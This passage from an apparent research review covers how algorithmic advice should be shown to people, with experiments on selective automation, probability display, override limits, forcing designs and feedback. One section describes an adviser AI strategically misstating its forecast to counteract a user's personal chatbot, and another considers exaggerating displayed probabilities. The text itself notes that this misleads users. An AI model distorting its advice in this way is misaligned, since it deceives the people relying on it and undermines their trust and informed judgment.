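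The improvement over constant advice is real but modest for this task. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, and predicting that risk for every defendant would have given a mean squared error of about 0.22. The average error is less informative because it favors extreme answers. Predicting zero risk for every defendant would have given an average error of about 33 points, lower than that of any group in the experiment.

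The last row of the table also overstates what better timing could achieve. The true answer is always 0 or 100 percent, so if the algorithm's prediction is higher than the participant's and closer to the truth, the defendant must have broken the terms. A participant who understood the rule could have worked out the answer whenever the prediction appeared, which no real system could make possible.

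Participants gave the algorithm's prediction much more weight when they saw it only sometimes. Its average weight was 0.81 with learned timing and 0.77 with random timing, but 0.32 when it always appeared. Among participants who received it at random times, those who happened to see it less often also gave it more weight. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect and suggest that people pay less attention to advice they see constantly, though they did not test this explanation.

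Constant advice also changed the estimates people made before seeing it. The algorithm never predicted zero risk, and participants who saw every prediction almost stopped estimating zero themselves. Participants without advice estimated zero in 10.5 percent of cases, and those with learned timing did so in 11.0 percent. In both groups, the zero estimates were more accurate than the other estimates.

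Better average accuracy can come with more errors of one kind. If an estimate above 30 percent counts as high risk, 23 percent of the defendants who kept to their terms were wrongly labelled high risk under learned timing, compared with 38 percent under constant advice. But 51 percent of the defendants who broke their terms were missed under learned timing, compared with 42 percent under constant advice. A court that worried mainly about missed violations might prefer constant advice.

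The model also learned only whether the algorithm or the person was likely to be more accurate, not how the person would respond to advice. It would therefore show a correct prediction to someone certain to ignore it, and withhold a prediction slightly worse than the person's own that might have led them to a good compromise. Noti and Chen caution that judges and other experts may respond differently from online workers.

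### Users with different aims

The discussion so far assumes that the user and the designer want the same result. If they don't, these methods can have the opposite effect. A loan officer who approves too many risky applicants may make better decisions for the bank if he is afraid to override a recommendation to refuse. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that pressure to follow advice may be useful in such cases, even though it keeps the user from acting on some of what he knows.

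An algorithm whose preferences differ from the user's can even help the user when it only draws up a shortlist. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver choosing among three routes. The first would suit her best, but 10 percent of the time she mistakes the second for the best. An algorithm that shared her ranking would offer the first two, and she would still choose wrongly 10 percent of the time. An algorithm that ranked the third route above the second would offer the first and the third, which she never confuses, so she would always choose the first.

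This works only if her best option is on the shortlist. A designer can help people by removing options they tend to mistake for the best one, but needs to know which options those are. Song and colleagues also find cases in which no fixed shortlist makes every kind of user better off, but a randomly varying one does.

### Users who consult an AI of their own

A manager who receives the shop's proposal may now ask a chatbot for a second opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) examines how an adviser should respond if it can predict the chatbot's recommendation but doesn't know whether the user will ask for it.

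Suppose the software's best forecast is 200 rolls and the manager also expects 200, but her chatbot would recommend 240. She weights her own estimate and the software's equally, and the chatbot's twice as heavily as either. If she consults the chatbot, she will order (200 + 200 + 2 × 240) ÷ 4 = 220 rolls.

If she consults the chatbot half the time, the software in this model should propose 184. She then orders 192 rolls when she doesn't consult it and 216 when she does, which reduces the mean squared error from 200 to 160. If she always consulted it, the software could get her to order 200 by proposing 120. The error is therefore largest when the software can't predict whether she will consult the chatbot, because no single proposal leads her to order 200 in both cases.

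The strategy works only if the manager takes the proposal at face value. If she discovers that the software proposes 184 when it expects sales of 200, she has good reason to correct for this or stop trusting it. A description of the software's inputs, which would otherwise help her use her private information, also becomes misleading because the proposal no longer reflects those inputs alone.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a small forecasting experiment in which 69 participants acted as city managers. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand but labelled it as coming from either the city's AI or a personal one. When participants saw both, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first estimate and divided the rest between the two. The researchers also tried a crude form of counteraction, in which the city's AI erred by as much as the personal AI but in the opposite direction.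 This reduced the average error but did not eliminate it.

Counteracting the chatbot improves decisions only if the adviser is right and the chatbot is wrong. The chatbot might recommend 240 rolls because the manager has mentioned the street fair or because it has found the fair's date in her email. If the adviser lowered its own proposal in response, it would offset the effect of information that justified departing from that proposal.

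## How much to reveal and which cases to automate

A designer who tailors advice to its users has to predict how they will respond, but there are too many possible designs to test them all. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; version of August 2026) reduces the problem to measuring a single curve. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment, but this study uses a different method and different participants.

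The method applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. It starts from a calibrated assessment, which is a probability that matches how often the answer is yes among cases given that probability. If an algorithm's probabilities are too high or too low, the designer can correct them using past cases with known answers.

V(x) is the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see a calibrated probability of x. If people see "70 percent" beside 1,000 statements and classify 690 correctly, V(0.7) is 0.69. The curve V reflects what people know, how hard they try and how badly they misuse the probability, so the designer doesn't have to measure these separately. Economists call such a summary a sufficient statistic, because it contains everything the designer needs to choose a policy. An organisation that already shows people exact probabilities can estimate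 the curve from its records, as long as it eventually learns the right answers.

### Which cases to automate

An algorithm working alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Automation is therefore more accurate than asking a person when

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

Here is how the rule works at three points on the curve that the researchers estimated for fact-checking:

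| Probability that the statement is true | People right | Algorithm right | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% | Automation |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% | A person |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% | Automation |

Passing 100 statements at 0.57 to people produces about seven more correct answers than automating them, but passing 100 statements at 0.81 produces about two fewer. An ideal user could always copy the more likely answer, so V(x) falls below the algorithm's accuracy only when people misuse its advice.

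### When to show the exact probability

Instead of showing exact probabilities, a designer can pool several kinds of cases and show the average probability. Suppose half the statements have a probability of 0.24 and half 0.81. If people see the exact figures, they get 76 percent right overall (73 percent of the first half and 79 percent of the second). If they see only the average, 0.525, they get about 63 percent right.

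Pooling does so badly here because V is convex, which means that the average of V at two probabilities is at least as high as V at their average. Showing exact probabilities is therefore always at least as good as pooling them. This remains true when the designer can automate some cases, because the policy's accuracy at each x is then the largest of V(x), x and 1 − x, and the largest of several convex curves is also convex. The best policy is to automate wherever V(x) is below the algorithm's accuracy and to show people the exact probability everywhere else.

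The opposite can happen if confident advice makes people careless. Suppose people who saw a probability near one half searched thoroughly enough to get 80 percent of the answers right. Showing them 0.525 for every statement would then lead to 80 percent correct answers, compared with 76 percent from showing 0.24 and 0.81. The curve would bulge upward in the middle, and the designer would do better to hide some of the algorithm's information.

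### The assumption that only the probability matters

These rules assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability x that the signal implies. A signal that means "exactly 70 percent" must lead to the same accuracy as one that means "either 50 or 90 percent, with equal chance". Without this assumption, a curve measured with exact probabilities would not predict accuracy when the designer pools several probabilities into one signal.

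The assumption can hold even when people reason imperfectly. For example, it holds for someone who gives the algorithm half the weight she should, if her evidence is independent of the algorithm's conditional on the truth. It can fail if people respond to a signal's wording as well as its meaning, or if their evidence overlaps with the algorithm's.

To see why overlap matters, suppose a person has exactly the same evidence as the algorithm. If that evidence gives a statement a 50 percent chance of being true, she will be right about such statements half the time. Now suppose the designer pools statements that the evidence proves true with an equal number that it proves false, and shows her "50 percent" for each. She can answer every one correctly from her own evidence, although x is the same as before.

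In the fact-checking experiment, the correlation between people's unaided assessments and the algorithm's was only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. This makes the assumption more plausible there than for a radiologist and an algorithm reading the same X-ray.

### The fact-checking experiment

In the first stage, 1,501 people from an online panel each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65 percent of which were true. They saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each statement. The model had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They reported using outside sources for 64 percent of the statements. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that increased with their accuracy.

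Participants classified 73.5 percent of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3 percent that GPT-4o would have achieved alone. They did better than the model when it put the probability between 33 and 69 percent, and worse outside that range. When it put the probability at 50 percent, for example, they were right 62 percent of the time. The curve of participants' accuracy against GPT-4o's probability looked roughly convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity.

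Agarwal and colleagues then used the curve to predict the accuracy of five policies and tested them on 2,000 other people, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy. They amended their registration, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024), for this second stage on August 30, 2024, before the stage began in September. They therefore could not have picked the policies after seeing the results.

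The last column of the table gives the average human time per statement, counting automated statements as zero.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate outside 0.33–0.69, show people the exact probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automate up to 0.39 and from 0.68, show people no individual assessment for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
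| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see no individual assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The most accurate approach was selective automation, in which the algorithm decides some cases alone and passes the rest to people. With exact probabilities, its accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher than when people decided every case with the same information, and 1.6 points higher than that of GPT-4o alone. It also cut the time people spent by more than half, which may matter more to an organisation than the gain in accuracy.

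The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people who saw no individual assessment, who did better than the curve predicted, probably because statements GPT-4o was confident about were also easier for people. The average probability over all statements is 0.65, but a random mixture of easy and hard statements is easier than a set that all have a probability of 0.65. So the assumption that only x matters was slightly wrong, but not enough to change which policies did best.

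### Why the assessment added so little after automation

Showing people GPT-4o's assessment raised their accuracy from 68.9 to 72.3 percent when they decided every case. With selective automation, it raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The assessment helps mostly in the confident cases, which automation had already handled. The remaining probabilities were between about 0.33 and 0.69, where the curve is fairly flat. People who saw no individual assessment knew that 57 percent of the remaining statements were true, and the curve predicts that they would get 64 percent right. Knowing whether a particular statement's probability was 0.5 or 0.65 would seldom have changed their answer, because their own search was usually more informative.

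Hiding the assessment also makes it worthwhile to automate slightly more cases. At a probability of 0.35, automation is right 65 percent of the time. People who see the 0.35 are right slightly more often, but people who see only the 57 percent average are right about 64 percent of the time. The designer should therefore automate such statements only if people won't see the assessment.

This result concerns a probability shown on its own. A fact-checking tool could also show the passage that led it to rate a statement as doubtful. This might help people most in uncertain cases, but the experiment did not test it.

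### Why three levels did as well as exact probabilities

The three-level policy divided statements into groups at probabilities of 0.40 and 0.68 and showed people the average for each group, which was 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81. The estimated accuracy curve is roughly straight within each group. Where the curve is straight, showing the average instead of the individual probabilities doesn't reduce accuracy. For example, suppose people get 75 percent right when shown 0.75 and 83 percent right when shown 0.87, for an average of 79 percent. On a straight line, they would also get 79 percent right if shown 0.81 for both.

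A three-level signal resembles the red, yellow and green labels that some organisations already use, but participants in the experiment always saw numbers. Someone who sees a red label might assume that the statement is almost certainly false, although 24 percent of statements in that category are true. A designer who uses colours should probably print the probabilities beside them.

### Why people responded too little

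Participants fell below the algorithm's accuracy in confident cases because they moved too little toward its assessment. They may have trusted the algorithm too little or themselves too much. Simple figures from the first stage suggest overconfidence. Participants were wrong about 29 percent of the statements they called definitely false and 16 percent of those they called definitely true.

Agarwal and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing people who saw the algorithm's assessments with people who did not. They used the answers of those who did not to estimate how strong people's own evidence usually is, after accounting for effort. They then matched the two groups by rank, pairing the strongest evidence with the most confident answers. This shows how people combined evidence of a given strength with the algorithm's assessment when they stated a probability.

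Ideal reasoning would have raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting only people's overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their neglect of the algorithm would have raised it by 0.1. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, which assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way and that time spent and use of outside sources fully capture changes in effort.

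The radiologists made the opposite mistake, giving their own reading roughly the right weight and the algorithm far too little. Suppose a piece of evidence should multiply the odds by 3. The weights estimated in the two experiments imply that people treated it like this:

| | Own evidence multiplies the odds by | Algorithm's evidence multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | 3 | 3 |
| Fact-checkers | 5.8 | 2.4 |
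| Radiologists | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. They base this conjecture on two experiments, which also differed in the task and in how much evidence people shared with the algorithm. If they are right, telling amateurs how accurate an algorithm is would help little, because their main problem is overestimating themselves.

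A designer might exaggerate the probabilities shown to people to offset their under-response. Agarwal and colleagues calculate what would happen if the system showed 100 percent whenever the true probability was at least 75 percent, and 0 percent whenever it was at most 32 percent, with smaller distortions in between. Accuracy would be 74.7 percent if people kept taking these figures at face value. Once they had learned what the figures meant, it would fall to 73.3 percent, slightly below the 73.5 percent predicted for showing the true probabilities. Selective automation achieves the higher accuracy without misleading anyone.

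### What changes with a better algorithm

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. Because V describes people, the researchers could combine it with the assessments of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without running another experiment. They did this for 5,000 of the statements, so the figures for GPT-4o differ slightly from those above.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
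|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation, exact probability for the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements passed to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, the best policy still passes 13.9 percent of statements to people, but the gain over full automation falls from 2.3 points to about 0.4. Most statements that go to people are near the edges of the 0.33–0.69 range, where people are only slightly more accurate than the model. If people made every final decision, they would do slightly better than the model alone with GPT-4o, but 3.4 points worse with GPT-5.6 Sol.

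These projections assume that human behaviour stays the same, and they may overstate what people could add. Participants often beat GPT-4o on uncertain statements by searching the web, which it could not do. GPT-5.6 Sol has probably already found the same pages, so the web may not settle a statement it still puts at 50 percent. People might then be right less than 62 percent of the time. But people might also rely more on a model they know to be better, which would bring them closer to its accuracy when it is confident.

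Wrong and ambiguous labels also limit what the comparison can show. The researchers checked 20 statements that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently misclassified and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12. The model may therefore be more accurate than 86.4 percent, and some of the remaining uncertainty may come from the database.

### When a better algorithm makes people careless

The case for hiding information is strongest where good advice causes people to stop thinking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models someone who can either accept an algorithm's answer or make an effort that guarantees the right one. Suppose she finds the effort worthwhile only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. If the algorithm leaves her 75 percent sure, she makes the effort and is always right, but if a better algorithm leaves her 85 percent sure,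 she accepts its answer and is wrong 15 percent of the time.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to choose candidates for a software job based on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the correct choices. Each recruiter had either no algorithm or one of three that differed in quality, and those with an algorithm knew roughly how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they judged another 32.

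| Algorithm | Accuracy of the algorithm alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Worse | 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the better algorithm spent much less time on each application than those with the worse one, but about as long as those with no algorithm. The unusual result is therefore the extra time recruiters spent with the worse algorithm. The number of sections they opened in each application did not differ clearly between the two algorithms.

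The evidence that the better algorithm led to worse decisions is also weak. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which gave more credit for confident correct answers, people with the worse algorithm scored higher, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better algorithm would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had followed it. They were attentive enough to intervene often, and doing so lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The model doesn't allow for this because in it, effort always leads to the right answer, whereas recruiters working alone were right only 72 percent of the time.

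Collins also notes that the algorithms differed in how they were described as well as in their accuracy. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the worse one had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. If the wording caused the difference in time, an organisation could keep the better algorithm and describe it more cautiously. Collins doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

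Fact-checkers also made less effort when the algorithm's prediction was more certain, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement when its probability was near 100 percent than when it was near 50. Yet this had little effect on the quality of their own evidence, except perhaps for statements that GPT-4o rated very likely to be false, and more precise advice still improved their decisions overall. A designer who wants to hide information to preserve effort therefore has to show that the lost effort would have been worth more than the information.

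### When a yes-or-no signal works better

Another reason to reveal less is that people may misuse exact scores. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose showing only whether the algorithm's score is above or below a chosen threshold.

Suppose an algorithm scores loan applicants by their estimated chance of repayment, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. A loan officer with no other useful information should approve every applicant above 50. She gives the score too little weight and approves only those above 65, so she wrongly refuses applicants between 50 and 65. If she instead learns only that an applicant scored above 50, she can infer an average score of 75, which is high enough for her to approve everyone in that group. This works because it groups the scores she would misuse with higher scores she would act on correctly.

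Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 150 loan specialists, who reviewed simplified versions of real applications. Some saw the exact score, some saw no score, and others saw whether the score was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70 percent. Those with the 50 percent threshold were the most accurate, by 4 points over people who saw exact scores and 6 points over people who saw none. They also decided about 7 percent faster than people who saw exact scores. When later given a choice, more than half of the participants preferred a yes-or-no signal or no algorithm to the exact score.

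This seems to conflict with the fact-checking experiment, where exact probabilities did no worse than a coarser signal. A likely explanation is that the loan specialists had nothing useful to add, since their own view of an application did not help to predict repayment once the algorithm's score was known. They could do no better than follow the algorithm, and a yes-or-no signal makes that easier. The threshold closed 40 percent of the gap between people who saw exact scores and an ideal user, which implies that the algorithm alone would still have beaten the specialists by about 6 points.

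The fact-checking data support this explanation. When Agarwal and colleagues changed the goal from accuracy to agreement with the algorithm, the best design became a two-level signal divided at about 0.52. A yes-or-no signal therefore suits organisations that must keep a human decision-maker who rarely knows more than the algorithm. Where people have useful private information, an exact score helps them judge when it is strong enough to justify an override. For example, a score of 51 is much easier to overturn than one of 99, but a yes-or-no signal divided at 50 shows them as the same.

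### Delegating to someone with different aims

So far, the only reason to take a decision away from people has been that they make mistakes. Xu considers an organisation that can either act on an algorithm's prediction or delegate the decision to an agent who has private information but may want something different. In this model, delegation is worthwhile only if the organisation would make the same decision as the agent given the agent's information.

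Suppose the bank requires a 90 percent chance of repayment, but its loan officer would accept 70 percent. When he interviews applicants, he learns good news about two thirds of them and bad news about the rest.

| Algorithm's score | After good news | After bad news | Officer approves | Bank would approve | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 50% | After good news | After good news | Delegate |
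| 70% | 85% | 40% | After good news | Nobody | Refuse automatically |

The interview separates the two groups by 45 percentage points in both rows, so it is equally informative in each. The officer uses it as the bank would in the first row, but in the second he would approve applicants at 85 percent, whom the bank wants to refuse.

A designer who measured V would detect this problem if V counted the decisions that were right by the bank's standards. Agarwal and colleagues allow this, since V can measure any outcome the designer cares about and can observe. However, an officer whose aims differ from the bank's may change his behaviour once he knows how the bank uses the measurements.

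### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have developed a related approach called learning to defer, or algorithmic triage. The system learns from records of human decisions which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Agarwal and colleagues associate this approach with Raghu and colleagues (2019) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020).

This approach can use every recorded detail of a case. If doctors are especially good at reading children's X-rays, for example, the system can learn to pass those cases to them even when its confidence is moderately high. A single curve V(x) would average over children and adults, though a designer could estimate a separate curve for each group.

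Agarwal and colleagues identify a weakness in these methods, which is that they treat human accuracy as fixed. Suppose a fact-checking system automatically labels a statement true when its probability of being true is above 0.58, and passes the rest to people without an assessment. Records of unaided decisions suggest that people would get 61.2 percent of the remaining statements right. The curve predicts 65.3 percent, because people will be less inclined to answer "true" when they know that the statements most likely to be true have been removed.

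The experiment did not include that policy, but the three-level signal provided a similar test. For statements in the lowest group, records of unaided decisions would have predicted 61 percent accuracy, and the curve predicted 73 percent. People were right 73 percent of the time. For the highest group, the records would have predicted 74 percent and the curve predicted 79 percent, and people were right 78 percent of the time.

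Both approaches use information the system already has to decide which cases to automate, so both can miss a rare fact that only a person knows. On the day of the street fair, the bread software treats it as an ordinary Saturday and may assign high confidence to its forecast. If its forecasts are usually better than the manager's on ordinary Saturdays, either approach will automate the order without asking her about the fair.

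### Asking for the person's estimate first

A system could avoid this by asking the person for an estimate, combining it with the algorithm's, and making the decision itself. It could give each estimate the right weight, so people's overconfidence and neglect of the algorithm would do less harm.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a statistical rule combining participants' stated probabilities with GPT-4o's would have been right 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.9 percent for selective automation with exact probabilities. The rule was barely more accurate than people already were in uncertain cases, and barely more accurate than the algorithm in confident cases, so people's estimates added almost nothing when the algorithm was confident.

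Participants had already seen GPT-4o's assessment when they stated these probabilities, so the comparison does not quite measure what a system could gain by asking people before showing them the assessment. People who saw no assessment spent slightly longer on each statement, and their estimates might have added a little more. But asking everyone first would take about 48 seconds of human time per statement, compared with 16 to 20 seconds under selective automation.

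The other difficulty is that people may stop reporting what they think. If the manager wants 240 rolls and knows the system will average her estimate with its forecast of 200, she can get 240 by reporting 280. Agarwal and colleagues left such systems out of their designs partly for this reason.

Asking first will probably help more in the shop than in fact-checking. Fact-checkers had the most to add when the algorithm was uncertain, and selective automation already passed those statements to them, whereas the manager has the most to add when the software is confident and wrong. A shop could automate most orders but first ask her whether anything unusual is happening that day. She could answer in a few seconds and would still mention the fair, though none of these experiments tested such a question.

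## Limits, prompts and feedback around overrides

A shop that lets its manager change every order an algorithm proposes can still influence how she does it. It might cap the size of her changes, make her think about the order before she sees the proposal, ask for a reason, or tell her how her changes turned out. Any of these can prevent harmful overrides just by making her override less often, without improving her choice of when to override.

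### Limiting the size of a change

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people will accept an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts a little. Participants used nine facts about each of 20 high-school students to predict how the students had ranked on a maths test. A statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Participants knew this when they chose whether to base their bonus on its forecasts or their own.

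| What people could change if they chose the model | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Each forecast, by up to 10 points | 76% | 71% |
| Each forecast, by up to 5 points | – | 71% |
| Each forecast, by up to 2 points | – | 68% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | – |

Giving people a little control over the model's forecasts raised take-up almost as much as giving them a lot. People who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, because more of them used it. In a further study, allowing small changes raised the share of people who chose another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 percent, so the effect is not specific to algorithms.

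In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 points had an average error of 17.9, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted them freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. People picked their own method, so these groups may have differed in other ways. But participants randomly offered the option of limited adjustments also did better than those offered unlimited ones.

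People who used the model without changing it had an average error of 18.2, not significantly different from 17.9. Limited adjustments therefore had no detectable effect on accuracy. Participants had no private information, so the limit helped by keeping them close to the model. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that a tight limit may not help forecasters who have important information that the algorithm lacks.

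They repeated the take-up result with a different forecasting task, but a related experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) was less encouraging. Its participants chose between an algorithm and an equally accurate human, and preferred the algorithm 66 percent of the time. Letting them adjust the recommendation raised that preference by 7 percentage points but made their decisions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust the worst recommendations. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, their summary of the work, Sele and Chugunova expect the balance between take-up and accuracy to depend on the person's expertise and the algorithm's reliability.

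Limits have a drawback for people with private information that these experiments could not show. In the earlier example, the software is exactly right on 90 percent of Saturdays and 50 rolls off on the rest, and the manager's estimate of the gap has an error with a standard deviation of 10 rolls. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Rule | Ordinary Saturdays | Unusual Saturdays | All Saturdays |
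|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the software | 0 | 2,500 | 250 |
| Adjust by the full perceived gap | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, but by no more than 10 rolls | 52 | 1,600 | 206 |
| Adjust in full, but only if the gap exceeds 30 rolls | 3 | 144 | 17 |

The cap roughly halves the damage from needless changes on ordinary days, but on the day of the fair it lets the manager add only 10 of the 50 rolls she needs. The cap would work better than free adjustment only if fewer than about 3 percent of Saturdays were unusual, and in that case forbidding all changes would work even better.

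A minimum size works much better here because it blocks the small changes and allows the large ones. It also fits the common complaint that forecasters make too many changes. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin report excessive adjustment at four companies and ask whether accuracy would suffer if forecasters made half as many changes. But the manager could get around a minimum by asking for 30 extra rolls when she wants 10, and both kinds of limit apply in the same way whether she is adjusting for a fair or acting on a hunch.

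### Asking for a reason

A shop could separate the two by asking the manager to explain each override. She can check a specific reason, such as "the council is closing the street for a fair", against a list of the software's inputs, but not a vague one such as "the forecast looks low". Even if nobody reads the explanations, having to write them discourages changes that she expects to make little difference.

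The evidence for this is mostly indirect. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) cites research in which people who must answer for their decisions examine information more critically and pay more attention to the cues they rely on, which may include an adviser's accuracy. But an accuracy rate is the same for every order, so paying more attention to it could change how much the manager follows the software without changing which proposals she rejects.

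Requiring a reason also addresses only one kind of mistake. According to Goodwin (2000), earlier research found that forecasters make unnecessary changes to reliable forecasts and also ignore forecasts that would be ideal starting points for adjustment. Having to explain every change may reduce unnecessary changes, but it doesn't help a manager who forgets the fair and accepts 200 rolls. The requirement makes it easier to accept an order than to change it, and adds to any fear of blame. A shop could offset this by occasionally asking her to explain an order she left alone.

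### Making people think before they see the advice

People may accept bad advice because they never form their own view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three remedies, which they call cognitive forcing functions. In one design, participants answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

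The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The table shows how participants did on the first choice, with the three designs combined because they did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing design |
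|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With the forcing designs, people rejected bad advice much more often, but they still did far worse than people who never saw it. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the figures, the share who chose the right ingredient when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 percent. People rejected more good advice too, but the increase was larger for bad advice, so they became somewhat better at choosing when to deviate.

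Good advice was three times as common as bad, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. If people responded the same way to an AI that was wrong in fewer than about one case in five, these designs would lower their accuracy. On the complete task, including the substitute, participants were right 33 percent of the time with a forcing design and 35 percent without one, a difference that was not significant.

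The delay adds up in routine work, where a manager who orders 40 products would spend 20 minutes a day waiting for proposals. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between acceptance and effectiveness, because people who liked and trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong. That correlation could partly reflect some participants' scepticism rather than the designs, since forcing did not significantly lower average ratings for liking and trust.

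The benefits were also uneven. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent when the AI was wrong. Among the others, the share rose only from 3 to 6 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

Deciding before seeing the advice suits people who accept advice too readily, but it may not suit people who average the advice with their own view. If the manager has to forecast total sales before she sees the proposal, she may split the difference between the two numbers. Asking her beforehand only whether anything unusual is happening avoids this problem. Showing the proposal first makes it the starting point, which helps when the algorithm is usually right. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own ended up 8.2 points away from it on average, while forecasts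 by people who had not seen it were typically 18.7 points away.

### Training, feedback and hints

Advice on request helps only if people know when to ask for it. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, studied this by having participants watch moving dots and judge whether some of them were drifting left or right. The algorithm was right 70 percent of the time on both easy and hard displays, and participants knew this. Unaided, a typical participant was right about 95 percent of the time on easy displays and 52 percent on hard ones, so the best plan was to ignore the algorithm on easy displays and follow it on hard ones.

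The first experiment had a dot version and a mammogram version, and the advice appeared automatically. Participants mostly ignored wrong advice on easy items. On hard items, they were right only about 60 percent of the time with advice, so they would have done better to follow it every time.

In the second experiment, 162 people could request advice by waiting one second. Some had practised only on easy displays, and others on hard ones too. Both groups requested advice on 8 percent of easy displays, but on hard displays the group with extra practice requested it 40 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the other group. The extra practice did not make people better at seeing the dots move. They apparently learned from it how bad they were at the hard displays, and then used more advice where they needed it.

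Some participants also received a summary of their accuracy on easy and hard displays after each block of 80. The summaries had no overall effect on requests, but they reduced requests from 24 to 15 percent among people who had practised only on easy displays. Liang and colleagues suggest that these participants may have used the summaries to follow their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

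In the third experiment, all 65 participants practised on both kinds of display and saw the algorithm's score beside their own. Half also read a hint that they could get 70 percent of hard displays right by using the algorithm on them. The group with the hint requested the algorithm on 56 percent of hard displays and was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 47 and 63 percent for the group without the hint. Neither difference was significant. In an unplanned later analysis, the group with the hint scored above 65 percent on hard displays in more blocks.

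Participants thus learned which type of display they needed advice on, but not how to tell good advice from bad on the hard displays. There, each group that requested advice accepted at least 83 percent of it, whether it was right or wrong. That was reasonable, since they had almost no other information. The bread manager's task is harder because her Saturdays are not already sorted into two obvious types.

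### Why average accuracy is not enough

An organisation can also tell users how accurate the advice is. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, from human experts and from systems that combine the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. Stating the accuracy increased the use of advice from every source, and participants made more use of the more accurate sources.

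That is a sensible response to an average, but an average can hide differences between types of case. In the dots experiments, the same 70 percent figure was a reason to ignore the algorithm on easy displays and to follow it on hard ones. Stated accuracy is more useful if it covers a recognisable type of case and appears beside the person's own accuracy on that type.

Averages can mislead even when they describe the manager's own overrides. Suppose she makes 20 changes in a year, half because of a specific event and half on a hunch:

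| Reason for override | Number | Software's average error | Manager's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific event | 10 | 50 rolls | 10 rolls |
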